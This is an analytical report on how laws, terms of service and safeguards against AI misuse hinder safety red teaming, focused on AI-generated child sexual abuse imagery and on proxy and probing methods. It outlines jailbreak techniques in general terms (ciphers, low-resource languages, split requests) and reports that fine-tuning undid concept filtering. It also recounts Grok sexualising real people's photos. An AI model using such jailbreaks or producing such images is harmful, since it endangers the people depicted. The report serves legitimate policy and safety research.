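# When restrictions aimed at AI harms constrain safety research

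## How a rule against misuse can reach the people testing for it

Governments and companies restrict what people may do with artificial intelligence to prevent harm. Criminal law forbids AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, terms of service forbid users to get weapons instructions from a chatbot, and export controls limit who may receive advanced technology. These rules also affect people who test AI systems to make them safer, because testing for a harmful behaviour often means producing it. Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about how much these rules hinder safety work, and about whether anyone could rewrite them to allow this work without also allowing misuse.

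A restriction is any law, contract term, licence condition or technical safeguard meant to prevent harm from AI. Hacking and copyright laws, though written for other purposes, count when someone applies them to an AI system. Safety research is work to find, measure or reduce harms from AI systems, whether it is done inside or outside the companies that build them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides the technical part of this work into four areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems already in use, and preparing society for failures.

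Much risk assessment is red teaming, which means testing a system as an adversary would, to find failures before real adversaries do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to computer security, where a red team has authority to imitate an attack on an organisation. AI researchers use the term more loosely. Their red teams look for many kinds of flaw besides security holes, and an outside team may not have permission from the company whose system it tests, which causes some of the legal trouble.

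A classifier is a model that sorts inputs or outputs into categories, here usually allowed and disallowed. A company may run one classifier on each question before it reaches a chatbot and another on each answer before the user sees it. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. An interpretability researcher might look for the activity inside a network that accompanies a false answer. This usually requires a copy of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and examples of such answers.

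### One act, two purposes

Misusers and red teams use the same techniques. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to jailbreak a model, or get past its safeguards, and attributes them to both groups. These include writing a harmful request in cipher, translating it into a language with little training data, and splitting it into steps that each look innocent. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it to withstand the attacks, so they need to make it fail and record specific examples. One recent initiative crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks. *Position*, a paper on child safety (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), describes companies also using red teams to find harmful prompts for training classifiers.

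Whether a rule against misuse applies to someone testing for it depends on how the rule is written. Some rules require proof of purpose. To prove wire fraud under U.S. federal law, for example, a prosecutor has to show an intent to defraud and a deception that would have cost the victim money or property. Other rules mainly concern the act or the object it produces. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, encountered both kinds while planning a study of commercial age-verification systems. Participants would have worn simple disguises and presented various identity cards to see what the systems accepted. The team worked with a legal clinic and resolved the hacking-law issue by designing the study so that it never gained unauthorised access to a computer. Fraud law was still a problem, including the statutes on false identity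 documents, which regulate making and using the forgery itself. A good test of a forgery detector needs a convincing forgery, so improving the experiment also brings it closer to the offence.

Rules against AI-generated material can also reach the people testing for it. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that British developers were criminally liable for creating such images, even to test a model's safety. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) review the law on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. They report that England and Wales have since enacted an exemption for authorised testers, which is not yet in operation, and that the United States has none.

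### Five ways research runs into a restriction

A rule against misuse can affect the people testing for it in five ways. It may forbid the testing outright, or leave unclear whether the testing is legal. A company or government may withdraw researchers' access, the law may bar them from holding the data, or their research tool may refuse the request. An invented case of each shows how they differ.

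Suppose a university team wants to know whether an image model will produce a nude picture of a named politician, in a country where creating one without consent is a crime. The only direct test is to ask the model for such a picture, and if the model produces it, the team has committed the crime.

Uncertainty about the law can lead researchers to drop work that no rule forbids. For example, a doctoral student might plan to send made-up applications to an AI hiring tool to see whether it favours men. If one lawyer calls this an ordinary audit and another calls it fraud, a student who is in the country on a visa may pick a different topic. Actual law has similar gaps. Xiao and colleagues say that how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main U.S. hacking statute, applies to adversarial attacks on AI is a significant open question.

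A researcher might spend a week coaxing a chatbot into writing phishing emails, intending to report the weaknesses. If the company's monitoring system flags and closes the account, two unrelated projects that use it stop as well. Longpre and colleagues stress this knock-on effect. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues grant that enforcement against suspected misusers can inadvertently hinder useful safety research.

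In a country where possessing terrorist recruitment videos is an offence, a group building a detector for them can train it on news footage but cannot measure how many real recruitment videos it misses. Child safety research already has this problem. Kale and colleagues note that the field has no standard evaluation dataset because access to the material is illegal.

In the last example, a safety team asks a coding assistant to write a program that sends thousands of jailbreak attempts to the team's own model. A classifier labels the request an attack, and the assistant declines, although no statute or contract forbids the work. A prosecutor's letter promising not to charge good-faith testers might have saved the doctoral student's audit, but it would not help this team.

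### What a claim of lost safety has to show

A restriction can make researchers' work harder without making AI more dangerous. The stronger claim, that it leaves AI systems less safe, is true only if five conditions all hold.

1. The rule's text covers the act. The claim breaks here if a court, or the drafting, leaves the research outside. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the U.S. Supreme Court held that people who have access to a computer do not break the federal hacking statute merely by using that access for a purpose the owner dislikes. Xiao and colleagues judge that the decision eased researchers' exposure without ending it.

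2. Researchers change what they do. Some do not. Many academics, on the same account, never consider the legal risk, or assume that their ethics board has handled it. Longpre and colleagues found much of the red teaming they knew of concentrated on OpenAI's models, despite the company's terms, and described enforcement there as often lax. If people carry on exactly as before, they may bear a personal risk, but no research goes missing. When they do give up lawful or useful work for fear of a penalty, or because they cannot tell where the line runs, the usual name is a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure.

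3. No adequate substitute exists. A researcher shut out of a commercial chatbot can download an open model and attack it at home, with no account to lose. The age-verification team looked to film props for a way round its own problem: a one-sided identity card, or one of a strikingly wrong weight, may serve a study and fool nobody elsewhere. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the question. Failures in a downloaded model are weak evidence about a product with millions of users and several layers of filters.

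4. Knowledge is lost. This link breaks if somebody else may lawfully run the test and shares the answer, or if the test would only have confirmed what the field knew. Permission alone is not enough to break it. U.S. law enforcement agencies may assess models for their capacity to produce child abuse imagery, Kale and colleagues observe, but may lack the budget or the technical skill to do so.

5. Systems are less safe as a result. Developers would have had to use the missing knowledge. In the Singapore agenda, Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that in child safety the science is comparatively mature, with standardisation, adoption and durable safeguards as the binding constraint. Kale and colleagues, writing about the same harm, list 15 open problems, several of them hard precisely because researchers cannot hold or generate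 the material. The two positions overlap on safeguards that survive tampering. To the extent that adoption is what holds safety back, though, freeing researchers to test would buy less than making companies use what they have.

All five links must hold, so a case can look strong at each one and still be doubtful as a whole. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the full chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The figure is only an illustration, and real links can hold partially. For example, a substitute may answer half the question, or knowledge may arrive a year late. Even a well-documented report that a researcher's account was closed settles little about safety, because it bears on the second link but not on the last three.

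### Accepted costs, and costs that fall on outsiders

Even a complete chain from a restriction to hindered safety research does not show that the restriction is a mistake. The people who wrote it may have foreseen the effect on research and accepted it. Kale and colleagues call the limits on child abuse material "ethical and necessary" and, in the same passage, say that they complicate safety work. Anyone who wants to loosen such a rule has to argue that the damage to research outweighs the rule's benefits, since its defenders already acknowledge the damage.

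When a rule obstructs research unintentionally, the problem is easier to fix because nobody wanted it. Longpre and colleagues think this describes most of the effect that terms of service have on researchers, since companies wrote the terms to deter malicious users and caught good-faith testers by accident. OpenAI's response to their proposal supports this view. After reading an early draft, the company extended its legal protection for security researchers to academic work on model safety, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted the restriction. But Longpre and colleagues also report that Midjourney, an image-generation company, added penalties for research into copyright infringement to its terms. That obstruction looks deliberate and has little to do with misuse, so whether the effect on research is unintended has to be judged separately for each rule.

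A criminal ban applies to a developer's own staff as much as to a university laboratory. Terms of service instead restrict independent researchers, meaning testers whom the developer neither employs nor chose, because a company needs nobody's permission to attack its own model. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centered AI, also lists suspended accounts and blocked requests among the obstacles these researchers face.

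What is lost at the fourth link depends on whom the restriction binds. If it binds everyone, the knowledge may not exist anywhere. When only outsiders are bound, the company may well know the answer, but the public loses a way to check the company's claims. That loss is smaller in one sense, because the people best placed to fix the model still have the information, but it is serious for a regulator, or for a customer deciding whether to trust a safety claim. Longpre and colleagues found companies' reports of their own red teaming largely irreproducible, and the Singapore agenda identifies a need for secure facilities for third-party scrutiny in every area of risk it covers.

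### Why research exceptions are often missing

A rule against misuse could exempt testers who perform the same acts as misusers. Drafters often have decent reasons not to include a research exemption, since it encourages people to label other work as research. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, recall that Japan used a scientific exception in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. They expect similar conduct under the European Union's AI Act, which exempts systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" and does not clearly exclude commercial laboratories. A firm could do its risky work under that exemption and let the results gradually enter its products, as already happens when research-only datasets end up in commercial use. The Act was new when they wrote, and they acknowledge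 that little such behaviour was yet on record.

Some harms do not depend on purpose. An abusive image made in a laboratory can leak, and looking at it may harm the testers. PublicTechnology reported that the British government's plans for authorised testing address both risks.

An exception for research is hard to police. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the hacking statute (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). It defined such research by its purpose, the care taken to avoid harm, and what the researcher does with the findings. It also said that claiming to do research is "not a free pass", giving the example of someone who finds flaws in devices to extort their owners. Prosecutors can apply that test because the conduct is over and they can read the person's messages. An AI company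 has to decide at once whether to answer a prompt, often with no evidence of who typed it or why.

Longpre and colleagues concede that distinguishing researchers from malicious users is the hard part of protecting accounts from suspension. They think it can be managed by having universities vouch for testers beforehand or an independent body help review appeals afterwards. Either arrangement needs staff and money, and someone has to take responsibility if a tester turns out to have lied.

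## When testing a model may itself be a crime: sexual abuse imagery

When an image model fails a test of whether it will generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the image that shows the flaw can be illegal, and producing it can be a serious crime.

The law is strict for good reasons. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child sexual abuse material online, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse (*AI CSAM Report 2026*, 2026). Many such images involve real children. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describes people altering innocent photographs of schoolmates, child actors and known abuse victims. Even when the child is invented, the model that made the image has often been trained on photographs of real abuse.

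### What US federal law forbids

In the United States, the legality of a sexual image depends on whom it shows and whether it is obscene. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the case law in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The First Amendment does not protect obscenity. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that it does not protect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) either, even when the material is not obscene, because the material records the abuse of a child and circulating it makes the harm worse.

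In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to computer-generated images that merely appear to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down this extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because nobody abuses a child to make a wholly virtual image. The government had argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, that the images encouraged abuse, that banning them would help eliminate the market for real material, and that their realism made real cases harder to prosecute. The Court held that none of these arguments justified the ban. It left in place the ban on "morphed" images, which are altered from innocent pictures of real children, because nobody had challenged that part of the law.

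Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which added section 1466A to the federal criminal code. This section makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess an obscene picture of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. It covers computer-generated pictures, and the minor does not have to exist.

Under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), courts consider an image obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if as a whole it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A red team's scientific purpose seems unlikely to help with the last part, because the test applies to the image rather than the experiment. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes the exceptions for sexually explicit images of children as narrow,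 and gives the example of a journalist photographing a soldier's abuse of a child in a war zone.

### Where each step of a test stands

A red team normally prompts the model, keeps the outputs, and passes the bad ones to whoever will fix the problem. Each of these steps creates a separate legal risk.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, pointed out to Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, that a tester who prompts a model for CSAM is technically requesting its production and then possessing it. Section 1466A requires that the person act knowingly but does not require a bad motive, so good intentions do not exempt the tester.

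The tester also cannot choose which legal category the output will fall into. Under the 2002 decision, an image of a wholly invented child would be protected speech if it is not obscene, but it loses that protection if the face belongs to an identifiable real child. Mai and colleagues describe a study of six synthetic face datasets in which a similarity measure matched generated faces to real people in the training data every time, although human reviewers judged some of the matches to be false. They also list images "indistinguishable from a real child" among the categories covered by the federal ban on possession. That category is hard to reconcile with the 2002 decision, and it describes what a good image model produces. A tester who relied on that decision might have to win the constitutional argument in court.

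Keeping the output counts as possession. Section 1466A has a defence for people who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. It could help someone who came across an image while testing for something else, since models sometimes produce explicit material that nobody asked for. It would not help a team that measures how often a model fails, because measuring a rate takes many attempts and the defence applies only to possession.

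Passing an image to a colleague, or to the company that built the model, could count as distribution. Red teams normally have a duty to report flaws, but a tester who does so by sharing an image could commit a second offence, on top of any committed in testing the model.

Federal law also requires online platforms to report CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they become aware of it. This duty makes sense for images that users upload, but if it also covers a company's own tests, the company would have to report its own employee. A university laboratory running a model on its own computers is not a platform, so it would ordinarily have no duty to report, but it would also have no protection for what it made. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that NCMEC is the only group with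 federal authority to handle this material.

Federal law has no exception or defence for research or testing, as Pfefferkorn told Landers, Cuevas and Craig in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*. Some states have exceptions, such as the one for adversarial testing in Arkansas's law on possession, but Mithani notes that a state exception gives no protection against federal charges.

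### The Anderegg decision

In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit appeared to loosen part of this law in a case unrelated to safety research. Meta had reported in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. Federal prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing, and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a child under sixteen. They conceded that none of the images depicted a real child.

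The trial court dismissed only the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed that dismissal on 25 August. The appeals court relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. Prosecutors argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had moved through interstate commerce, but the judges replied that the film reels in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. Prosecutors also argued that *Stanley* covered only pornography involving adults, but the judges read the decision as depending on where the material was kept rather than on its content.

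The remaining question was whether protecting children could justify an exception. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Supreme Court had allowed a state to punish possession of CSAM at home, and prosecutors wanted the same treatment for virtual images. The Seventh Circuit found that each of their justifications had already failed in *Free Speech Coalition*. That 2002 decision had left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the government only restated its old arguments. The judges also looked at the research themselves, without reaching a conclusion.

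This ruling would give a company's lawyers little reassurance. It concerns possession in a private home, not in an office or university laboratory. An employee who tests from home would usually exchange material with a company's servers, and *Stanley* gives no right to send or receive obscene material. The ruling also depended on the government's concession that the images showed no real child, and a tester could not count on the same concession. It binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

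More importantly, the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor remain. A red team that gets a positive result has produced an image, so a right to keep it at home would not remove the team's main legal risk, a production charge. In those three states, a private person now has a constitutional defence to a charge of possessing obscene virtual images at home, but that defence probably does not cover a safety engineer who keeps the same images on an office server. *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, a Tech Policy Press analysis of the earlier trial court ruling, concluded that prosecutors still had sufficient options even for wholly AI-generated images.

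Prosecutors use these options. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix of at least half a dozen cases in which the Justice Department had brought obscenity charges over fully virtual AI images. In June 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man of Receiving Child Pornography* (2026), a federal jury took about 50 minutes to convict a man whose conduct included using an AI website to depict female celebrities as abused minors. Neither he nor Anderegg was testing a model for safety. A prosecutor might well leave a careful red team alone, but the team would still depend on the discretion of that prosecutor and any successor.

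The Supreme Court may revisit the possession question. Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* wrote separately to ask for its guidance. They raised an argument the prosecutors had not made, that a market for virtual images might increase demand for real ones to train on, since researchers have found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image models. That would bring virtual images closer to the reasoning in *Osborne*. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 10 November 2026) still called for the Court to clarify the law. A ruling either way on possession at home would not make it legal for a laboratory to produce the images.

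### England and Wales, and Germany

Mai and colleagues explain that in England the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs" of children, and that the second term includes photorealistic AI images. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers "prohibited images", which include cartoons and other unrealistic pictures. Because English law does not depend on obscenity, a tester there cannot argue that the child was invented and the image was not obscene.

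| What the image shows | US federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| A real child, in an innocent photograph altered to look sexual | Illegal; appeals courts have mostly refused constitutional protection | Illegal if indecent and photorealistic |
| An invented child, obscene | Illegal to make or share; illegal to keep, except at home under *Anderegg* | Illegal as a pseudo-photograph or a prohibited image |
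| An invented child, photorealistic but not obscene | Protected speech under the 2002 decision, though the statute's wording may still reach it | Illegal if indecent |
| A cartoon or drawing that is not obscene | Protected speech | Illegal if it meets the definition of a prohibited image |

English law also makes it an offence to possess materials that teach people how to create CSAM, including AI-generated imagery. This could be a problem for a red team's written report, because a useful report explains how the model failed in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the failure, and the same detail could serve as instructions. American federal law has no equivalent offence.

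The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added an offence of making, possessing or distributing a "CSA image generator". The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) summarises the offence, due in force on 29 June 2026, as possession of AI models "which can create CSAM". On that wording, a general-purpose model that failed a safety test might be illegal to possess. Mai and colleagues read the offence more narrowly, as covering only programs made with the intention of creating CSAM. Their reading would protect ordinary developers, but it would give less protection to a researcher who deliberately adapted a model to produce such images in order to study how others do it. The exemption for authorised testers, which is not yet in force, comes from the same Act.

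The two legal systems differ more on images of adults. Creating an intimate image of a real adult without consent is now an offence in England and Wales. In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 punishes distributing such images but not creating or possessing them. Some states go further. Minnesota, for instance, forbids anyone who controls a website or software from letting users "nudify" an identifiable person. Still, an American company that tests whether its model will undress adults in photographs usually commits no federal crime if it doesn't share the results.

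German criminal law generally punishes only intentional acts unless a statute also covers negligence. This helps a developer who released a model in good faith and did not foresee its misuse. It helps a tester less, because a person can act intentionally by recognising that a result is possible and accepting it. Someone who prompts a model to see whether an illegal image will appear has already recognised the possibility. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) lists researchers, along with developers and company representatives, among the people who can face legal risk for providing a generative model. One co-author works for the Bavarian office that prosecutes cybercrime.

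### What testers and companies report

The legal risk harms safety mainly by deterring companies from testing. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* provides the best evidence that it does. It found that legal risk was hindering red teaming for CSAM at the mainstream companies that build AI models. Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote the report, later told Hendrix that employees feared going to prison for doing their jobs, and that companies worried about both prosecution and publicity.

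The finding comes from a small part of the study. The group interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025 about how AI-generated CSAM affects many parts of society, and red teaming was one of several topics. Only eight interviewees worked at online platforms, a category that included AI companies. The others included NGO staff, academics, police officers, school trainers and victims. Pfefferkorn reports that the group recruited most interviewees through existing contacts or publicly available contact details, but could not get interviews with vendors that sell red-teaming services.

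That last gap is serious because vendors would know which tests clients ask for, which tests lawyers cancel, and whether companies hand the riskiest work to outsiders. Platform staff can describe their own employer, but they have an interest in blaming the law, since saying a test was illegal is more comfortable than admitting nobody paid for it. The interviews are good evidence that the fear exists, but they do not measure how many tests companies dropped or whether those tests would have found anything new.

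Thorn is a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. David Rust-Smith, a senior engineer there, told Mithani that when one of Thorn's models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners with authority to store and review CSAM. Developers of other software would look at the errors, change something and try again, perhaps several times a day. Thorn's engineers still get the work done, but each round takes longer.

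Rust-Smith said that Thorn would do more red teaming and research on specific models if it could, "but we don't, because there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky. This report of a chilling effect is unusually credible because Thorn knows the subject, has no image generator of its own to excuse, and says it gave up work it wanted to do. His explanation suggests that clearer law might recover some of the research even without a full exemption, because part of what Thorn avoids may already be legal. But this is one organisation's testimony, and it doesn't show how much additional testing would have improved any model.

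Some companies say they test despite the risk. In 2024 several of them, including Meta, Microsoft and the image-model sharing site Civitai, committed to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Thorn ranks this among the most significant measures a developer can take. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material and continue to assess what the company's models can do.

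These statements show that the law has not stopped all testing in this area, but they are much weaker evidence on whether anyone runs the forbidden test. Anthropic did not describe its methods. A company could truthfully say it does red teaming for child safety if it only tested whether a chatbot will write abusive text, which the federal statutes on images do not cover, or tested an image model on lawful substitute material. Mithani found that few companies discuss the subject publicly, possibly because they fear the legal consequences. If so, the legal risk also makes it harder to find out how much damage it does.

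There is also no good measure of how many abusive images are generated because a model was not tested. Frontline staff at mainstream platforms told the Stanford group that they believed AI-generated CSAM was still uncommon on their services. But the platforms did not systematically try to establish whether the material they reported to NCMEC was AI-generated, so it may have been more common than staff believed.

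### Grok as a test of the legal explanation

A scandal at the end of 2025 helps test the claim that safeguards are weak because of the law. On Christmas Eve, Elon Musk announced an image-editing feature for Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. Pfefferkorn's *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* recounts that users of the social network X then asked Grok to strip photographs of real women and children down to bikinis or less, and that Grok often did so. Hendrix cites Reuters figures showing that users made 102 attempts to put people into bikinis in one ten-minute period, and that Grok produced the edit in about one case in five.

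Pfefferkorn used the episode to argue for a safe harbour that would let companies test their models without fear of prosecution. The general argument is sound, but Grok is a weak example.

Users made their requests openly on X, where anyone could see the results. Whatever the law had prevented xAI from learning before the launch, the company knew about the problem within days. It may have known earlier. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix about a Business Insider report, published some months before, in which about a dozen people who worked on training Grok described seeing many user requests for AI-generated CSAM.

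The company was still slow to respond. On 3 January, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), X blamed the users who had entered the prompts and threatened them with suspension and legal consequences. It then limited some requests to paying subscribers. In mid-January, after regulators had opened investigations and some countries had blocked the chatbot, X announced that it would stop Grok from creating images of people in revealing clothing, but only in places where the law forbids them. Landers and colleagues reported that the separate Grok Imagine app was still producing explicit images. Pfefferkorn contrasts this with the summer of 2025, when xAI intervened quickly after Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". A chatbot's persona may be easier to correct than an image editor, but the comparison does suggest that the company could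 act quickly when it wanted to.

The legal explanation also does not cover the images of adults, which made up much of the scandal. Federal law did not forbid xAI from privately testing whether Grok would edit a photograph of a woman to put her in a bikini. A team could have run that test before Christmas without producing any CSAM. It would have shown that the editor readily sexualised photographs of real people, which was reason enough to delay the feature, even if the test left open how the system treated pictures of children.

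Other American companies work under the same federal law, so the law cannot by itself explain why xAI did so much worse. Pfefferkorn described xAI as a possible outlier among the larger platforms, most of which are more averse to risk. Some of the difference may be visibility, since Grok posted its images on a public network while other chatbots answer in private, but xAI's choices seem to explain more of it. The technology blog Pixel Envy reached a similar view in *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*. It agreed with Pfefferkorn that the law limits testing and should change, but doubted that xAI was much interested in making its model safer.

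The case against xAI is incomplete because outsiders do not know what the company tested. Pfefferkorn told Landers and colleagues of having no view into Grok's internal safeguards, and stressed that effective ones are hard to build because users keep finding ways around them. The law would make this harder even for a company that was trying. xAI could have blocked edits of real people's photographs, or switched the feature off, without testing anything illegal. But to keep the feature and show that it never sexualised a child, the company would have had to attack its own safeguards repeatedly, and any successful attack could have produced an illegal image.

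## What proxy tests can and cannot show

Developers who cannot legally ask an image model for CSAM can skip the test or run a lawful one instead. Kale and colleagues write that companies report doing both. The lawful version is a proxy test, in which the tester measures how the model handles substitute material and infers what the result of the forbidden test would have been.

Almost everyone who works on the problem depends on proxies, because in the United States only law enforcement may generate CSAM to assess a model. Kale and colleagues explain that hotlines such as NCMEC may store the material and train detectors on it, but may not generate it. Developers can compare images with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known CSAM, and in limited cases they may train a detector on numerical summaries of material found on their own platforms.

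### The assumption behind the inference

A proxy test is informative if the model responds to the substitute and the real target in the same way, in the respect that matters. Testers usually have to argue that it does by pointing to similarities between the two, because checking would require running the forbidden test.

Mai and colleagues give two reasons why the assumption might be false. A model's weights may represent the target differently from the substitute, and offenders may customise models in ways that researchers did not simulate. The test can also mislead if the substitute and the target differ in difficulty. If the substitute is easier to draw, a model may be able to produce it but not the target, so the test raises a false alarm. If the substitute is harder, a model may fail to produce it but still be able to produce the target, and the tester wrongly concludes that the model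 is safe.

Proxies also bypass some safeguards. Commercial image generators often have filters for sexual requests and images. A request for a child wearing glasses doesn't trigger these filters, so the result shows what the model can draw but not what the product would block.

### How a model combines two concepts

CSAM combines two concepts, a child and sexually explicit conduct, that a model can learn separately. A training set without CSAM may still contain family photographs and adult pornography. Deleting known CSAM from the training data may therefore not be enough to make a model safe, because the model can combine separately learned concepts in a new image, an ability called compositionality.

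Kale and colleagues showed the effect with harmless concepts. They trained image models on photographs of blond people and photographs of people in glasses, but none showing both. The models could draw blond people wearing glasses if the training set was large enough.

A theoretical framework described by Mai and colleagues helps explain why size matters. The combined ability depends on the product of the separate abilities. As a simplified illustration, suppose a model gets each of two concepts right 30% of the time, independently of the other. It gets both right only 9% of the time. At 90% for each concept, it gets both right 81% of the time. The combined ability can therefore stay low for much of training and then rise quickly, and a test on a small or half-trained model could miss it. Mai and colleagues also cite benchmarks in which image quality fell as prompts combined more concepts,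 so success with two simple concepts may not carry over to a more complicated scene.

People can combine tools as well as concepts. An offender might take a general inpainting model, which fills in a selected part of a picture, and load an add-on file trained on one person's face. Neither is an abuse generator by itself. Mai and colleagues report that inpainting can also bring back nudity that developers thought they had removed from a model. A company that tests each component separately could find no problems and still release a harmful combination.

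### Filtering children out of the training data

One proposed remedy is to keep pictures of children out of training sets that include adult sexual content. Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which OpenAI and Google have pledged to follow, include this measure. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it would work.

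The team first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned images. The best one caught 93.9% of the child images in a hand-labelled sample of CC3M, a public collection from which the team downloaded 2.3 million images. It also flagged 35% of the images without a child. The filter removed 27.2% of the whole training set. On LAION-Face, a collection of 34 million images, the same detector caught 87.3% of child images. A more accurate combination of detectors would have needed an estimated 11,920 days to label that collection. The team estimated that at least 9,800 child images remained in CC3M after filtering, and about 519,000 in LAION-Face.

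The team then trained versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, on the filtered and unfiltered collections. They asked each version for pictures of a child wearing glasses, as a stand-in for sexual conduct. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take them for a child. Paid raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

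The main measure was the number of attempts an adversary needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If one attempt succeeds with probability *r*, *n* independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With prompts the researchers wrote from a template, an adversary needed 12 attempts on the filtered CC3M model and 9 on the filtered LAION-Face model. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of a little over one in five per attempt. When a language model refined the prompts, the numbers fell to 9 and 7.

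Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of chosen images, removed most of the remaining protection. The team fine-tuned each filtered model for 16 minutes on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children. Afterwards, the CC3M model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no more attempts than its unfiltered counterpart.

The researchers also tested what a perfect filter would achieve, using Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released in November 2022, after their version of Stable Diffusion was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. They then fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of it, and 87 of 100 new images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

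Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to models that stay on a company's servers, and none to models whose weights anyone can download. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger. Fine-tuning taught the model a concept it had never seen, and there is no obvious reason this would work only for harmless concepts. The first conclusion relies on the attempt counts, which could be very different for CSAM. The team acknowledges that CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses, and that the test did not cover body poses or pictures without faces. But commercial models learn from far larger collections, where the same filter would miss many more pictures of children.

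The filter made the children in the models' images look older. Raters put their average age at about 15 for the filtered models, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered ones. After fine-tuning, the average fell to between 10 and 11. The filter failed by the study's criterion, which counts anyone under 18 as a child, but it did make young children harder to depict. A test with glasses cannot show whether that would deter an offender, because that depends on what the offender wants.

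### Examining a model without producing a picture

Other researchers try to avoid generating anything. Most of their work concerns LoRA (low-rank adaptation) files, small add-ons that specialise an existing image model. Offenders make and trade LoRAs that produce CSAM. A site that hosts LoRA files cannot lawfully run a suspicious one to see what it generates.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, introduced a method called Gaussian probing. An image model of this type starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. The method loads the add-on, gives the model random noise with no prompt, and records the activity in one or more inner layers at each step. It then averages the recordings over all the steps and over many samples of noise:

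Φ(Δ) = (1/*mT*) Σⱼ Σₜ *H*ₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

Here Δ is the add-on, νⱼ is one of *m* noise samples, *T* is the number of steps, and *H*ₜ is the activity at step *t*. Each add-on yields one list of numbers, and a simple classifier learns to sort the lists. The test never runs the stage that would turn the model's internal state into a picture.

The team began with a proxy, adult pornography. They trained 1,000 add-ons on pornographic images and 1,000 on harmless ones, then repeated the comparison with about 1,000 add-ons from the sharing site Civitai. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen add-on of the target type ranks above one of the other type. Guessing scores 0.5. On the Civitai add-ons, Gaussian probing scored 0.924, and a cruder method that uses the raw weights scored 0.920. The cruder method relied partly on the size of the changes an add-on makes, which an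 uploader can disguise. When the team rescaled the add-ons to remove that clue, its score fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing scored 0.943.

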